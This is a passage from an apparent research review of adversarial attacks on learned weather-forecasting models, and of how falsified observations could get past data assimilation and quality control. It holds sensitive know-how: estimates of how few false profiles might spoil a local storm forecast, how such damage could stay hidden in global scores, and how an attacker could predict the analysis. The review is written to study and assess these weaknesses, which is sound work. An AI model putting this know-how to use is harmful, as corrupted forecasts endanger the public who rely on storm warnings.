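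Researchers could test this safely using existing systems that simulate the whole forecasting chain with artificial observations. They would compare coordinated false data with random errors of the same size, and vary the number of independent sources the attacker controls. They would then measure how much of the false data the system accepts and how far it changes the analysis and the forecast. Until someone does this, the number of sources needed to get a false storm past a real forecasting centre's quality control remains unknown.

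## Whether a few influential observations are enough

An attacker who can choose which observations to falsify may not need many. Some observations influence the analysis far more than others, as Cardinali found, and storms form and small errors grow quickly over some thinly observed parts of the ocean. A few false readings there might spoil the forecast for a city thousands of kilometres away two or three days later.

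Besides influencing the analysis, the false readings have to produce a pattern that the forecast model amplifies. The amplified error then has to produce the kind of weather the attacker wants in the forecast for the target location.

### Benefit, influence and harm

Let F be a number computed from a forecast, such as tomorrow's wind speed over a port. The forecast sensitivity to an observation is how much F changes when that observation rises by one unit. The sensitivities to all the observations form the list s = Kᵀg, the same gradient as before with F in place of the attacker's loss. Centres that run physical models calculate g by running a linear version of the model backwards from the forecast to the analysis. Cardinali considers this method useful for forecasts up to 24 to 48 hours ahead, because the linear version is also simplified and becomes less accurate with time.

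Centres mostly use sensitivity to find out which data are useful. They let F be the error of a 24-hour forecast, which combines squared errors in wind, temperature and surface pressure over the whole globe. An observation with departure dᵢ then changes the error by about sᵢdᵢ, and a negative value means the observation improved the forecast. The sum over all observations approximates the total improvement from using the new data instead of the background alone.

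This improvement arises because observations help the forecast slightly more than they harm it. Ingleby (2024), in *Data assimilation diagnostics*, a training lecture from ECMWF, reports that only 50–52% of observations of any type improve the 24-hour forecast. The true share may be even lower, since *Evaluation of adjoint based observation impacts as a function of forecast length* finds that centres overestimate the share of helpful observations at short range when they judge forecasts against their own analyses.

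An observation's average benefit is therefore a poor measure of the harm it could do. Suppose a balloon's temperature reading changes tomorrow's forecast wind over a port by 0.5 m/s for each 1 °C of departure, and the departure is 1 °C. If the same 0.5 m/s change happens on many days, and brings the forecast closer to the real wind on 52% of them and further away on 48%, the average benefit is only 0.02 m/s. Someone who could make the reading wrong by 4 °C without having it rejected could shift the forecast by 2 m/s, 100 times the average benefit.

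Rankings of observation types also don't show how much false data could change a particular forecast. Ingleby credits one wind-measuring satellite, Aeolus, with about 3% of the total reduction in global forecast error before its loss in 2023. That figure measures how much genuine data improved a worldwide score, and false data from the same satellite could have had a much larger or smaller effect on the forecast of one storm. Influence on the analysis is not a reliable measure of effect on the forecast either. According to Cardinali, one infrared instrument had the most influence on ECMWF's analysis in September 2008, but a group of microwave instruments did more to reduce forecast error.

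### What happens when a whole class of data is missing

An observing system experiment measures the value of data more directly, by rerunning the assimilation and forecasts without that data. *A comparison of observing system experiments with the physics based IFS* (Bormann, Pinnington and colleagues, 2026, ECMWF Technical Memorandum 937) reports such experiments for both the physical IFS and the learned AIFS.

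The experiments covered June to August 2022 and December 2022 to February 2023. One run used all the data, and four others each left out one class: conventional observations (stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys), microwave measurements from satellites, infrared measurements from satellites, or satellite-navigation data. The last class records how the atmosphere bends signals from navigation satellites, which reveals temperature at high levels and humidity lower down. For each run, 4D-Var produced a set of analyses, and both models made ten-day forecasts from them. The researchers used the older version 1.1 of AIFS and did not retrain it for the poorer analyses. They compared the forecasts with ECMWF's operational analyses from day 2 onwards, because errors in forecasts and analyses are harder to separate before then.

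| Data withheld | Where the loss did most damage below the stratosphere | AIFS compared with IFS |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Northern Hemisphere outside the tropics | Larger losses. In the tropics, at least double for upper-level wind at day 5 and still detectable at day 10 |
| Microwave | Southern Hemisphere outside the tropics | Larger losses, with the same doubling and persistence in the tropics |
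| Infrared | Smaller losses, clearest in the Southern Hemisphere | Larger losses, with the same doubling at day 5 in the tropics |
| Satellite navigation | Upper levels | Similar losses. In the tropical stratosphere, much weaker and mostly gone after day 4 |

The losses were modest for such drastic cuts. Leaving out any one class of observations raised the day-5 error in upper-level wind by less than 10% in both models. The largest losses in AIFS came from removing conventional data in the north or microwave data in the south. Either removal made the five-day forecast about as accurate as a forecast for six hours later had been with all the data. AIFS was still more accurate than IFS when both lacked the same class.

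Bormann and colleagues give two likely reasons why AIFS lost more. First, when a model adds less error of its own, a larger share of the forecast error comes from the starting state. This fits the results in the tropics, where AIFS had both its biggest advantage over IFS and its biggest extra losses. Second, AIFS errors were mostly 10–25% smaller to begin with, so the same absolute increase is 11–33% larger as a percentage. This explains part of the difference but is too little to explain a doubling.

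Their other reason is that the analyses no longer resembled those AIFS had trained on. Without conventional data, average sea-level pressure fell by up to 2 hPa at high latitudes, and the lower atmosphere in parts of the tropics cooled by more than 0.4 °C. They suspect that, where the analyses changed most, this mattered more than the first reason, and they suggest retraining AIFS on the altered analyses to test this. If they are right, false data could harm a learned model just by making the analysis unlike those it trained on, largely regardless of how the data affected any particular storm.

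### Why missing data differ from false data

In these results, losing every conventional observation reduces forecast skill by only six hours. That does not put a limit on what an attacker could do with a few false observations, because a missing observation and a false one change the analysis in different ways.

Let p be the value that the background and all the other data would predict for a reading y, and let S be the reading's influence on the analysis at its own location. By a formula in Cardinali's lecture, removing the reading changes the analysis there by

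S(p − y).

Adding a false amount f to the reading changes it by

Sf.

Removing a reading therefore has the same effect as replacing it with p, the value predicted by the rest of the system. An attacker who alters the reading instead can choose a value that changes the analysis more. If S is 0.2 and the unaltered reading is 1 °C above p, removing it cools the analysis by 0.2 °C, while raising it by 4 °C warms the analysis by 0.8 °C.

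The gap between the effects of falsifying and removing readings grows with the square root of their number, as does the advantage of a chosen perturbation over random noise. If 10,000 readings had equal sensitivity and independent differences from p of about 1 °C, falsifying each by 1 °C would move the forecast 100 times as far as removing them all. This factor is an upper limit because background errors extend over wide areas, so the differences cancel less than independent ones would. Quality control would also reject some of the false data, but it would not stop data from being removed.

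In another respect, the experiments withheld far more data than most attackers could control, because they removed an entire class of observations worldwide for three months at a time. This also made each background forecast slightly worse. The results therefore set neither an upper nor a lower limit on the damage from a few false readings. They do show that a centre can still make good forecasts if it recognises and discards bad data, even a great deal of it.

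Ordinary faults have produced false data. Ingleby reports that in December 2023 ECMWF found some aircraft reporting their latitude with the wrong sign, which placed their measurements in the wrong hemisphere. If those aircraft had stopped reporting, the analysis would have relied on other data, but a misplaced report that passed quality control would have pulled the analysis towards weather from the other side of the equator. Cardinali found that wind estimates from geostationary satellites made ECMWF's 24-hour forecasts worse on average in the summer of 2006. The likely cause over the South Atlantic was that the data provider had assigned clouds the wrong height, but over the Indian Ocean the cause was probably a fault in the forecast model.

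#### A late balloon and a missed storm

The closest historical parallel to a damaging false observation is an accident from December 1999, when the German weather service's 24-hour forecast got both the position and the strength of the storm Lothar wrong. Lothar brought gusts of 40 m/s (144 km/h) to Karlsruhe.

The service traced the failure to how it had used observations over the Atlantic. Two days before the storm struck, a weather balloon on the far side of the ocean had not reached the required height, so the station launched another 114 minutes later. Following the rules, it sent the new measurements as a correction with the original time, so recipients could not tell from the message that there had been a delay. The second balloon had risen through noticeably different air, in the region where the storm would develop.

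Most other centres stopped accepting data sooner and had less trouble with the late report. The German service's earlier run, which also closed before the report arrived, forecast the storm better than the later run that included the misleading report. The report helped create a difference in the analysis that was pronounced near the surface but hard to notice higher up. Within a day, this difference had travelled over 1,000 km and met a jet stream, which amplified it.

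The service then reran its system accepting only observations within 90 minutes of the analysis time, instead of three hours, and got a very good forecast. The narrower window also excluded other mistimed data, so the rerun can't show how much of the error came from the balloon alone. The old system also treated all observations in the window as simultaneous, whereas 4D-Var compares each one with the model at its reported time. 4D-Var would handle a late balloon much better if the time were reported correctly, but a false time could still introduce an error. Lothar was also unusually hard to forecast. EUMeTrain, a European training project for satellite meteorology, notes that no numerical model predicted the two most intense storms of that month well. A small error that would have no effect in an ordinary week may decide the outcome in such a case.

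### Adding observations where they should matter most

An attacker would look for the places where false observations would most affect a forecast. Meteorologists have spent decades testing a similar approach to improve forecasts. They work out where extra data would most help predict an important storm, then send aircraft to collect them. *A Review of Targeted Observations* (Majumdar, 2016) describes field campaigns and assimilation experiments that tested this idea. Early trials, around 2000, often cut forecast errors in the region of interest by 10–20%.

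Later results were less encouraging. *Impact of Targeted Winter Storm Reconnaissance Dropwindsonde Data on Mid-latitude Numerical Weather* (Hamill, Yang and colleagues, 2013) examined a US programme that made 98 flights between January and March 2011. The aircraft released 776 dropsondes, instruments that measure the air as they fall by parachute. Forecasters chose the storms, and an ensemble method predicted where extra data would reduce the forecast error most. Hamill and colleagues ran ECMWF's system with and without the dropsondes, keeping the roughly 10 million other observations in each cycle, and measured errors within 10° of each place where severe weather was expected.

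About as many forecasts got worse as got better, and the average difference was not statistically significant. The benefit was not obviously larger for the storms that forecasters had given the highest priority. Hamill and colleagues suggest that better models and more satellite data had left less for the dropsondes to correct, and that a single aircraft could not cover the whole sensitive area.

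These two explanations have different implications for an attacker. An accurate dropsonde can only correct an existing error, so it adds little when the background is already right. A false one can introduce an error on any day, since a good background does not make the region less sensitive. But if the sensitive area is too large for a handful of accurate profiles, it is also too large for a handful of false ones. The flights averaged about eight dropsondes each, with professional planning, and still could not reliably improve forecasts.

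Recent observations have sometimes made a large difference to a forecast. Bader, Anderson and Graham (2000), in *The relative utility of current observation systems to global-scale NWP forecasts*, studied 20 cases in which data from the 15 hours before a 60-hour forecast began had markedly improved it. They then withheld types of observation to find out which had been responsible. Because they chose cases with large improvements, the study doesn't show how often such cases occur. Extra dropsondes have also improved forecasts of typhoon tracks, which can depend on the winds around a single storm.

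#### Balloons before a blizzard

A clear effect on the analysis can fade before it reaches the forecast, as happened with a blizzard that left up to 96 cm of snow in Rhode Island in February 2026. WindBorne, which operates long-flying weather balloons, had a cluster of them around the upper-level disturbance that later helped create the storm. In *Assessing the Impact of WindBorne Balloons on the February 2026 AR*, Burg, Hutchinson and colleagues (2026) withheld data from the company's own learned model, one source at a time, leaving out WindBorne's balloons, ordinary weather balloons and one type of microwave data.

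Near the disturbance, the company's balloons changed the analysis more than either of the other sources did. Their effect moved downstream with the disturbance and was still the largest of the three in the core of the developing system after 30 to 36 hours. But withholding any of the sources moved the 50-member ensemble's average storm track by no more than 10 to 20 km and changed its central pressure by at most 0.15 hPa. The tracks of individual members moved by up to 60 or 70 km.

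The balloons had a larger effect in a physical model, which seems to contradict ECMWF's finding that the learned model was more sensitive to missing data. But the two studies made different comparisons. Burg and colleagues compared the average of a learned ensemble with a single physical forecast, and averaging hides changes that differ between members. ECMWF compared single forecasts from both models over six months. The balloon result also comes from only one blizzard, studied by a company that sells the data.

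The difference between individual ensemble members and their average matters for an attacker. *The contamination of 'data impact' in global models by rapidly growing mesoscale instabilities*, which compares forecasts made with and without selected data, warns that small, fast-growing disturbances can contaminate the difference between them. A change in one forecast is therefore weak evidence that the observations steered it. An attacker who only wants a different forecast could benefit from this growth, but one who wants a particular storm over a particular city has to predict how the disturbances will grow.

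### How few is a few

The earlier example of a lone thermometer gives a rough estimate of how many false profiles an attack on a single local forecast might need. In that example, the error in the analysis was still 61% of its peak 200 km away. If each false profile covers a circle with a 200 km radius, a sensitive area 1,000 km across needs about six profiles, and one 2,000 km across needs about 25. This estimate assumes that few accurate instruments observe the same air. The Lothar case suggests that one profile can sometimes contribute a lot if it is in the right place when a storm is about to develop.

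An attacker who controls a few fixed stations can't choose when those stations will fall within the sensitive area. They might wait months for a storm to form nearby, and then have little choice over which city's forecast suffers. A few stations could therefore be enough to spoil some forecast on some day, but to spoil the forecast of a chosen event, the attacker would need data sources that happen to cover that day's sensitive area.

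A polar-orbiting satellite covers nearly every such area. With measurements 120 km apart, it would have about 220 measuring points in an area 2,000 km across, with several channels at each. An attacker who compromised this one source would control thousands of readings, but each would have little influence, and many would compete with data from other satellites. The attacker would therefore need to compromise only a few organisations but falsify many observations.

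Damage to one local forecast could also go unnoticed in global scores. An area 1,000 km across is about 0.15% of the Earth's surface, so doubling the typical forecast error there would raise the global root-mean-square error by only about 0.2%. The ECMWF results are averages over whole hemispheres and the tropics, so the small losses they show don't rule out a serious local failure.

Making forecasts worse across the globe is much harder. Removing a whole class of data reduced AIFS's skill by about six hours at most, so a few false stations could hardly make a noticeable difference to the global average. An attacker would need false data over much of the world, consistent enough to pass quality control. A few sources could supply that only if they were satellites or processing centres that handle large shares of a class. ECMWF's experiments show roughly how much skill would be lost if staff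 identified such a source and discarded its data, but not how much damage it could do while the forecasting centre still trusted it.

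## Whether the attacks exploit flaws in the models or real atmospheric sensitivity

A small change to the starting state can ruin a forecast for two reasons. The network may have learned a false connection, so that its output changes in response to a pattern that doesn't matter in the real atmosphere. Or the real atmosphere may amplify the change, as it might amplify a slight shift in the jet stream upstream of a storm, in which case the forecast should change too.

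An attack could be more dangerous if it exploits real atmospheric sensitivity than if it exploits a flaw in the model. Assimilation should remove most of the fine patterns that make no physical sense, and a physics-based forecast from the same analysis would look normal, which would expose the attack. More of a smooth, balanced pattern could survive assimilation, and the physics-based forecast would then go wrong too, so a centre could not protect itself by going back to its older model.

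### Random noise and chosen patterns

The simplest test is to add random noise to the starting state and see how much the forecast changes. Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence*, tested FourCastNetv2, NVIDIA's successor to FourCastNet, this way. They added noise independently to all 73 variables at every grid point and made 30 forecasts of 84 hours at each noise level. With noise of up to 10% of each variable's standard deviation, the forecast storm stayed close to the real track. With noise of 20% or more it strayed further, but even at 50% it moved in roughly the right direction. The forecast storm was too weak at every noise level, and also when no noise was added.

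For temperature, 10% is around 2 °C, nearly 30 times the GenCast budget if that budget is 7% of a background error of 1 °C. The forecasts became nonsensical when the noise had a nonzero average, but the smallest such shift was 2% of each variable's mean, or 5 to 6 °C for temperature near the ground and about 20 hPa for surface pressure. A forecasting centre would be unlikely to miss a global error that large.

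*Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used far stronger noise, equal to a full standard deviation of each variable. SFNO, the type of network behind FourCastNetv2, and Microsoft's Aurora both removed the noise and went on to produce realistic weather. Aurora did so even when it started from a picture of a cat. Huawei's Pangu-Weather reduced the noise but drifted towards physically unrealistic fields, and the noise severely disturbed GraphCast and AIFS. No usable analysis contains errors that large, so these last two results give little reason for concern about the versions of GraphCast and AIFS that NOAA and ECMWF run.

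GraphCast performs better when the perturbations are a more realistic size. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, added noise to the geopotential field at about a quarter of the typical error in ECMWF's analysis. The resulting error shrank at first, but from the third day it doubled about once a day, as errors also do in physics-based models.

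None of this says much about an attack, because a random change and a chosen one of the same size can have very different effects. Let A be the matrix that turns a small change δ in the starting state into the resulting change Aδ in the forecast. The growth of the change is

‖Aδ‖/‖δ‖,

where ‖ ‖ measures overall size. Suppose that one direction in 1,000 makes a change grow tenfold, while all the others shrink it to a tenth. A random change spreads over every direction, so on average it shrinks to √(0.001 × 10² + 0.999 × 0.1²), or 33% of its original size. A change along one of the growing directions becomes ten times as large, which is 30 times the effect of the noise. A model could therefore pass every noise test and still be easy to attack.

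Physics-based models have such directions too. Meteorologists call the fastest-growing ones singular vectors, and ECMWF has long used them to create the different starting states of its physical ensemble. Winkler and Denhard (2025), in *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction*, looked for them in Pangu-Weather. They started with random noise, ran the model forward repeatedly, and used the results to find patterns that grew. These patterns were organised around the day's weather and grew from the start of the forecast, whereas random noise may take days to develop into a growing pattern.

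### Tiny errors grow too slowly in learned models

In one respect, learned models are less sensitive than the atmosphere. In a physics-based model, a very small error first grows extremely fast in showers and thunderstorms, then spreads to larger scales. The smaller the error, the faster its initial growth. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense. Selz and Craig reported in 2023 that Pangu-Weather lacks this effect, and in 2026 that other learned models lack it too.

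Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, confirmed this by giving physics-based and learned models perturbations of several sizes. Large perturbations grew similarly in both. The smallest grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two in the physics-based models, but no faster than large ones in the learned models.

They attribute this to the training data, which leave out small and fast processes. This explanation could be tested because the official Pangu-Weather has separate networks for different time steps. In the network with a 24-hour step, errors grew slowly whatever their size. In the network with a one-hour step, errors grew rapidly at small scales, somewhat as in a physics-based model, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3. The learned models may therefore forecast well partly because they are insensitive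 to the smallest errors.

The evidence for ensemble models such as GenCast is less direct. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them with ECMWF's physical ensemble on one date in June 2021. In all four, the differences between forecasts spread to larger scales, as they should. NeuralGCM, a Google model that combines physical equations with a neural network, started with much too little spread at wavelengths of about 400 km, and its spread stayed too low. GenCast and the AIFS ensemble already had about as much spread at that scale as the physical ensemble in their first forecasts, so there was little early growth to observe. The spread also came from the models' internal noise, not from changes to the starting state.

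These results count against the idea that learned models are simply more fragile, since an attacker cannot rely on a tiny, arbitrary disturbance to disrupt their forecasts. But the weak growth of small-scale disturbances in these models probably makes a deliberate attack easier to aim, because fewer uncontrolled disturbances develop before the attack reaches its target.

### Whether a network's gradients match the physics

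An attack follows the network's gradient, so it exploits real atmospheric sensitivity only as far as that gradient is physically correct. Meteorologists get such gradients from an adjoint, a linear model that they run backwards. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) notes that running an adjoint is mathematically equivalent to the method used to train neural networks. But a network can forecast accurately and still have the wrong gradient, because its training rewards only accurate forecasts.

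*Assimilating Observed Surface Pressure into ML Weather Prediction Models* (2024) describes earlier work that found unphysical sensitivities in GraphCast and NeuralGCM, particularly in how the sensitivities vary with height. Differences in sensitivity between a learned model and a physics-based one are hard to interpret, because the two usually differ in resolution and variables as well.

*Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using a much simpler system, a simulated two-dimensional layer of fluid heated from below. The researchers trained four networks on the same simulations and compared each network's gradient with the exact one from the simulation's adjoint. All four forecast well, but their gradients differed greatly.

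Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much of an attack would carry over to the real flow. Let g be the true gradient, h the network's gradient and θ the angle between them. An attacker with a small budget ε, measured as overall size, does best in the network by moving directly against h. This lowers the loss by ε‖h‖ in the network and by ε‖g‖cos θ in the real flow, so the share that carries over is

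cos θ × ‖g‖/‖h‖.

The study gives averages for cos θ and for the size of the error h − g relative to g, which together determine ‖h‖/‖g‖. The last column below is calculated from these averages.

| Network | Rank in forecast accuracy | cos θ | Share of the attack's effect that carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | 0.8 | Nearly all |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | 0.3 | About 15% |
| AFNO | 3 | 0.5 | About 30% |
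| FNO | 4 | 0.3 | About 15% |

Forecast accuracy was a poor indicator of gradient quality. The second most accurate network had a gradient no better than that of the least accurate, so an attack on it would mostly exploit false connections.

Even a poor gradient can be useful. In a system with 5 million values, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.0004 with the true gradient. A cosine of 0.3 would make the chosen change hundreds of times as effective as random noise in the real system. One perturbation can therefore exploit both a model's flaws and the atmosphere's real sensitivity, to differing degrees. However, no one has measured these cosines for GenCast, and a layer of heated fluid is very different from the global atmosphere.

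GraphCast seems to respond realistically to ordinary errors. Toedtli, Ahijevych and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble Covariance Propagation with Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*, used it to carry an ensemble's errors from one assimilation cycle to the next over a month of real observations. The errors had about the same size and structure as those from a physics-based model. But an attacker searches for exceptional errors, and agreement on average is weaker evidence that the model responds realistically to those.

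### Trying one model's perturbation in another

Another way to separate flaws from real sensitivity is to optimise a change in one model and test it on a second. If the change works only in the first, it probably exploits something specific to that model.

Vonich and Hakim tried to improve GraphCast's forecasts by changing its two input grids. For 732 starting times in 2020, they searched for changes that would bring the forecast closer to the weather that followed. These changes cut the ten-day error by 86% on average and were about as large as the usual errors in an analysis. The method requires data on the weather being forecast, so it can't yet improve real forecasts.

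They gave several reasons for doubting that their changes amounted to an adversarial attack. One was that attacks increase the loss, whereas their changes reduced it. This is a weak argument, since a targeted attack also minimises a loss, as the one on GenCast does. A better argument is that their changes had to improve the whole global forecast at 56 successive times, which leaves much less room to exploit flaws in the model than changing the wind over one city. The average change was also smooth and physically coherent, and mostly strengthened the large-scale overturning of air in the tropics.

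Results from a second model, Pangu-Weather, were mixed. At day four, the changes reduced GraphCast's error by 62% but Pangu-Weather's by 21%. Some of the benefit could not have carried over, because Pangu-Weather reads only one of the two altered grids and omits some of the variables.

In a later study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), Vonich and Hakim tried to remove the part specific to GraphCast. At each step of the search, they accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts. Otherwise, they could adjust only GraphCast's weights. The table gives the average reduction in error from the altered starting state alone, over 36 dates and forecasts of up to ten days.

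| Rule for accepting a change | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast must improve | 79% | 14% |
| Both must improve | 31% | 21% |

Most of GraphCast's original gain therefore came from changes that helped GraphCast but not Pangu-Weather. Requiring the models to agree removed many of these changes and helped Pangu-Weather more. The same rule could presumably help an attacker find a perturbation that misleads several models, though with a weaker effect on each.

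Changes to a forecast's starting conditions can exploit errors in physics-based models too. Vonich and Hakim describe earlier work that searched for the changes that would most reduce such a model's 48-hour forecast errors. Different ways of measuring the error gave very different changes that worked about equally well, and these often made the first 12 hours of the forecast worse. The changes compensated for the model's faults as well as errors in the analysis.

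The 2026 study also explains why an optimised starting state can look noisy. GraphCast removes fine noise in its first step, so the noise hardly affects the loss and optimisation does little to eliminate it. A perturbation may therefore contain fine noise that the attack doesn't depend on. Testing this would require filtering out the noise and running the forecast again.

#### Signs of flaws in the attacks themselves

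Ueyama and colleagues tested directly whether the GenCast attack removes rain in a way that makes physical sense. The perturbations were largest high in the atmosphere, but the local processes behind heavy rain occur mostly in the lower and middle atmosphere. The attack also pushed GenCast's internal representation of the weather away from its usual course. The researchers' own method, which guides GenCast's noise removal instead of changing the grid directly, kept closer to that course and made its changes lower in the atmosphere. At its strongest setting, it removed 85% of the rain, compared with 95% for the attack, but disturbed the forecast for the rest of the world much less.

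The attack's perturbations reduced the rain in GraphCast's forecasts for cases from India and Brazil, but not by enough in one from Japan. This partial success could mean that the attack found some real atmospheric sensitivity. But GenCast and GraphCast both learned from ERA5, so they may share some false correlations, and image attacks also often transfer between networks. The Japanese case involved a typhoon, which learned models tend to forecast differently even without tampering.

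Attacks on cyclone tracks show a similar mixture. *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models* (Froelich and Engelke, 2026), presented at the European Geosciences Union's annual meeting, describes attacks on the operational version of GraphCast. The attacks controlled the tracks effectively but did not produce realistic gradients of temperature, wind and geopotential. The forecasts became even blurrier than GraphCast's usually are, and a version trained to show more fine detail had the same problem. A cyclone can therefore follow a believable track but have an unrealistic structure, which a forecaster could check. But forecasters who are used to blurry forecasts from learned models might not think the structure odd.

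### The same search in physics-based models

Meteorologists were looking for small changes that would alter a storm long before learned models existed. As Ueyama and colleagues recount, Ross Hoffman proposed in 2002 that small, designed disturbances could steer the weather because the atmosphere is chaotic. In 2005 John Henderson, Hoffman and others studied the idea using 4D-Var. If someone replaces the observations with the weather they want, 4D-Var searches for a small change to the starting state that would produce it. *Maximizing simulated tropical cyclone intensity with action minimization* (2019) used the adjoint of a physics-based model, the Weather Research and Forecasting model (WRF), to find disturbances that would make a simulated cyclone as strong as possible.

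Researchers did this work to understand or control the weather, and they made the changes to a simulated atmosphere. But a given change to a model's starting state produces the same forecast whether it describes real air or comes from false data. Neural networks therefore did not introduce the vulnerability to optimised changes.

Neural networks have reduced the effort and computation needed for the search. A physics-based search needs many computationally intensive forecasts and an adjoint, which takes great effort to write and maintain. Neural networks supply the gradient automatically. Ueyama and colleagues report that the GenCast attack takes about 14 seconds per event in their 12-hour setting.

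#### A hybrid model

In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched for extreme storms in NeuralGCM, which solves physical equations for the large-scale flow. They started from Hurricane Fiona, which moved north towards Canada in September 2022, and looked for a similar starting state from which, two days later, the storm would hit the US east coast as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The search penalised large changes to the starting state and rapid adjustment in the first hour, because noise otherwise built up in the starting state.

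The altered storm turned west and reached a central pressure of 919 hPa, compared with 976 hPa in the unaltered forecast. Hakim and Agrawal also made 1,000 forecasts with random temperature changes of similar size, and none came close to that result. The researchers could also turn four other hurricanes into similar storms.

Most of the effect came from changes outside the hurricane, which shifted and weakened a trough in the jet stream that later merged with the storm. Changing only the hurricane's surroundings produced a storm of 954 hPa near the coast, while changing only the hurricane itself mainly delayed its movement north. Meteorologists recognise this mechanism, and it involves the sort of broad patterns that data assimilation filters out least.

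The result also held when Hakim and Agrawal ran the altered starting conditions in two finer versions of NeuralGCM, each with a separately trained network. The pressure rose only to 927 and 929 hPa, and the storm stayed within one cell of the coarse grid. But the model used for the search has a grid spacing of 2.8°, which is far too coarse to represent a hurricane's core. The trough also became nearly as cold as any on record for the time of year. A traditional high-resolution model might produce a different result, and they leave that test to future work.

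#### From a learned model to a physical one

Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone*, did make the move to a fully physics-based model. They used the learned model FuXi to find the starting change that would most alter a typhoon forecast after five days, then put the same change into WRF. In symbols, with M for the forecast model and X₀ for the original starting state, they looked for the δ that would

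maximise ‖M(X₀ + δ) − M(X₀)‖, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ budget.

The difference in the forecast was measured as energy in a 10° by 10° box around the storm. The change to the initial conditions was limited to wind and temperature over most of the western North Pacific and part of Asia. Its total size was capped at about the usual analysis error, equivalent to roughly 0.9 m/s of wind or 0.5 °C of temperature if spread evenly.

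For Typhoon Chanthu in 2021, the change moved the five-day forecast position by more than 1,400 km in both FuXi and WRF. In both models, it had more effect than random noise of equal size or a set of real 36-hour forecast errors, though the effect was slightly smaller in WRF. The shift had a physical explanation, because the change, among other things, strengthened the subtropical high north of the storm and weakened a trough over western China, so that Chanthu went west instead of turning north. The study covered 12 typhoons, and the changes grew rapidly in both models in a variety of cases.

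This is the strongest evidence that learned models can find real sensitivities. It also means a physics-based forecast might not expose an attack. If a false analysis contained a pattern like the one for Chanthu, both kinds of model could forecast the wrong landfall, and their agreement would make the forecast look more reliable.

The GenCast attack might not work in a physics-based model. Pu and colleagues removed scales below about 200 km from the gradient so that their search could not exploit the finest patterns, but the GenCast attack used no such filter. Pu and colleagues' search also had an easier goal, since it could move the typhoon anywhere.

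The budgets also differ, though by less than they seem to. The area that Pu and colleagues could change covers about 10% of the Earth. If the GenCast budget is 7% of the background error worldwide, an attack confined to that area could reach about 23% of the error there. The smallest budget in the typhoon study corresponds to about 35% of the main one. A change half the main size moved Chanthu less than 400 km in five days.

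### The comparison still missing

No published study appears to have taken a perturbation designed to make a learned model produce a chosen false forecast and run it at the same size in a fully physics-based model. Pu and colleagues made this comparison, but only for perturbations that maximise error. Ueyama and colleagues name such a test as a next step for weather control, but warn that it is difficult. Physics-based models need a balanced starting state, in which wind, pressure and temperature fit together, and may quickly damp a perturbation that lacks this balance.

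A fair test would use the same date, target forecast, lead time and limit on perturbation size in the neural network and the physics-based model. It would also compare the attack with random noise of equal size and with the best perturbation found by a search in the physics-based model. Without that search, a weak effect in the physics-based model could mean either that the attack had exploited a flaw in the network or that no perturbation that small could produce the target forecast.

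Researchers would also need to test the broad and fine parts of the attack separately. If the broad part caused most of the forecast error in both the learned and physics-based models, the attack would exploit real atmospheric sensitivity. If the attack needed the fine part and failed in the physics-based model, it would depend largely on a flaw in the learned model. A broad pattern could also work only in the learned model. Assimilation might not remove that pattern, but a physics-based forecast from the same analysis would differ from the learned model's forecast, which would alert the forecasting centre.

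## What an attacker would have to know and keep up

In laboratory experiments, researchers attack a model they have access to, starting from a state they already know. A real attacker would have to choose false observations before the analysis exists, perhaps without access to the exact model, and might have to keep sending them until someone acts on the forecast.

### Public weights and operational versions

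Imgrund and colleagues assume that the attacker has white-box access, which depends on developers publishing their models. They suggest that developers have done so because nobody had raised significant security concerns. But a centre may run a different version from the one an attacker can download. For example, NOAA's AIGFS is a retrained version of GraphCast, so an attacker with only the original weights has a closely related model rather than the target itself.

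No published study appears to have measured how much of an attack survives this kind of retraining. However, optimised changes partly transfer between different models, from GraphCast to Pangu-Weather and from GenCast to GraphCast. They should transfer better to a retrained copy, which has the same design and much of the same training. Keeping the latest weights secret would therefore make an attack weaker and less predictable, but probably wouldn't prevent it.

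An attacker who tampers with observations also needs to know that day's gain, which they cannot derive from the network's weights. ECMWF documents its assimilation method, so a capable attacker could build an approximation, but its errors would add to those from using the wrong version of the model.

### An analysis that does not exist yet

False observations have to reach the centre before it calculates the analysis, so the attacker can't know the exact state they are trying to perturb. Imgrund and colleagues suggest predicting that state. GenCast reads two grids 12 hours apart, and an attacker could forecast both from the two grids before those, 12 hours ahead for the earlier grid and 24 hours ahead for the later one.

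They do not report a test of this. In their experiments, they calculated each perturbation from the ERA5 states and then added it to those same states, so the results assume an attacker who knows the unaltered analysis perfectly.

That is a substantial assumption, because an attacker's forecast of the analysis would be wrong by much more than the size of the perturbation. The study's estimate of the background error σ is the typical error of a 12-hour GenCast forecast, so an attacker who used GenCast would be wrong by about σ for the earlier grid and by more for the later one. If the perturbation is at most 7% of σ, the attacker's error would be at least 14 times as large.

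The attack could still work, since the perturbation only has to push the real state in a harmful direction. For a small perturbation of fixed overall size, the share of the best possible effect that remains is

cos φ,

where φ is the angle between the gradient at the predicted state and the gradient at the real one. In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so the attacker would lose nothing. In a real weather model the gradient depends on where the storms and jet streams are.

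Suppose the attacker's only error is that the weather, and the gradient with it, lies 100 km from where they expected. A wave-shaped perturbation of wavelength λ then keeps a fraction cos(2π × 100 km/λ) of its effect, which is 95% for a wavelength of 2,000 km and zero for 400 km. Uncertainty about the state therefore weakens fine patterns, as assimilation does, and leaves broad ones largely intact.

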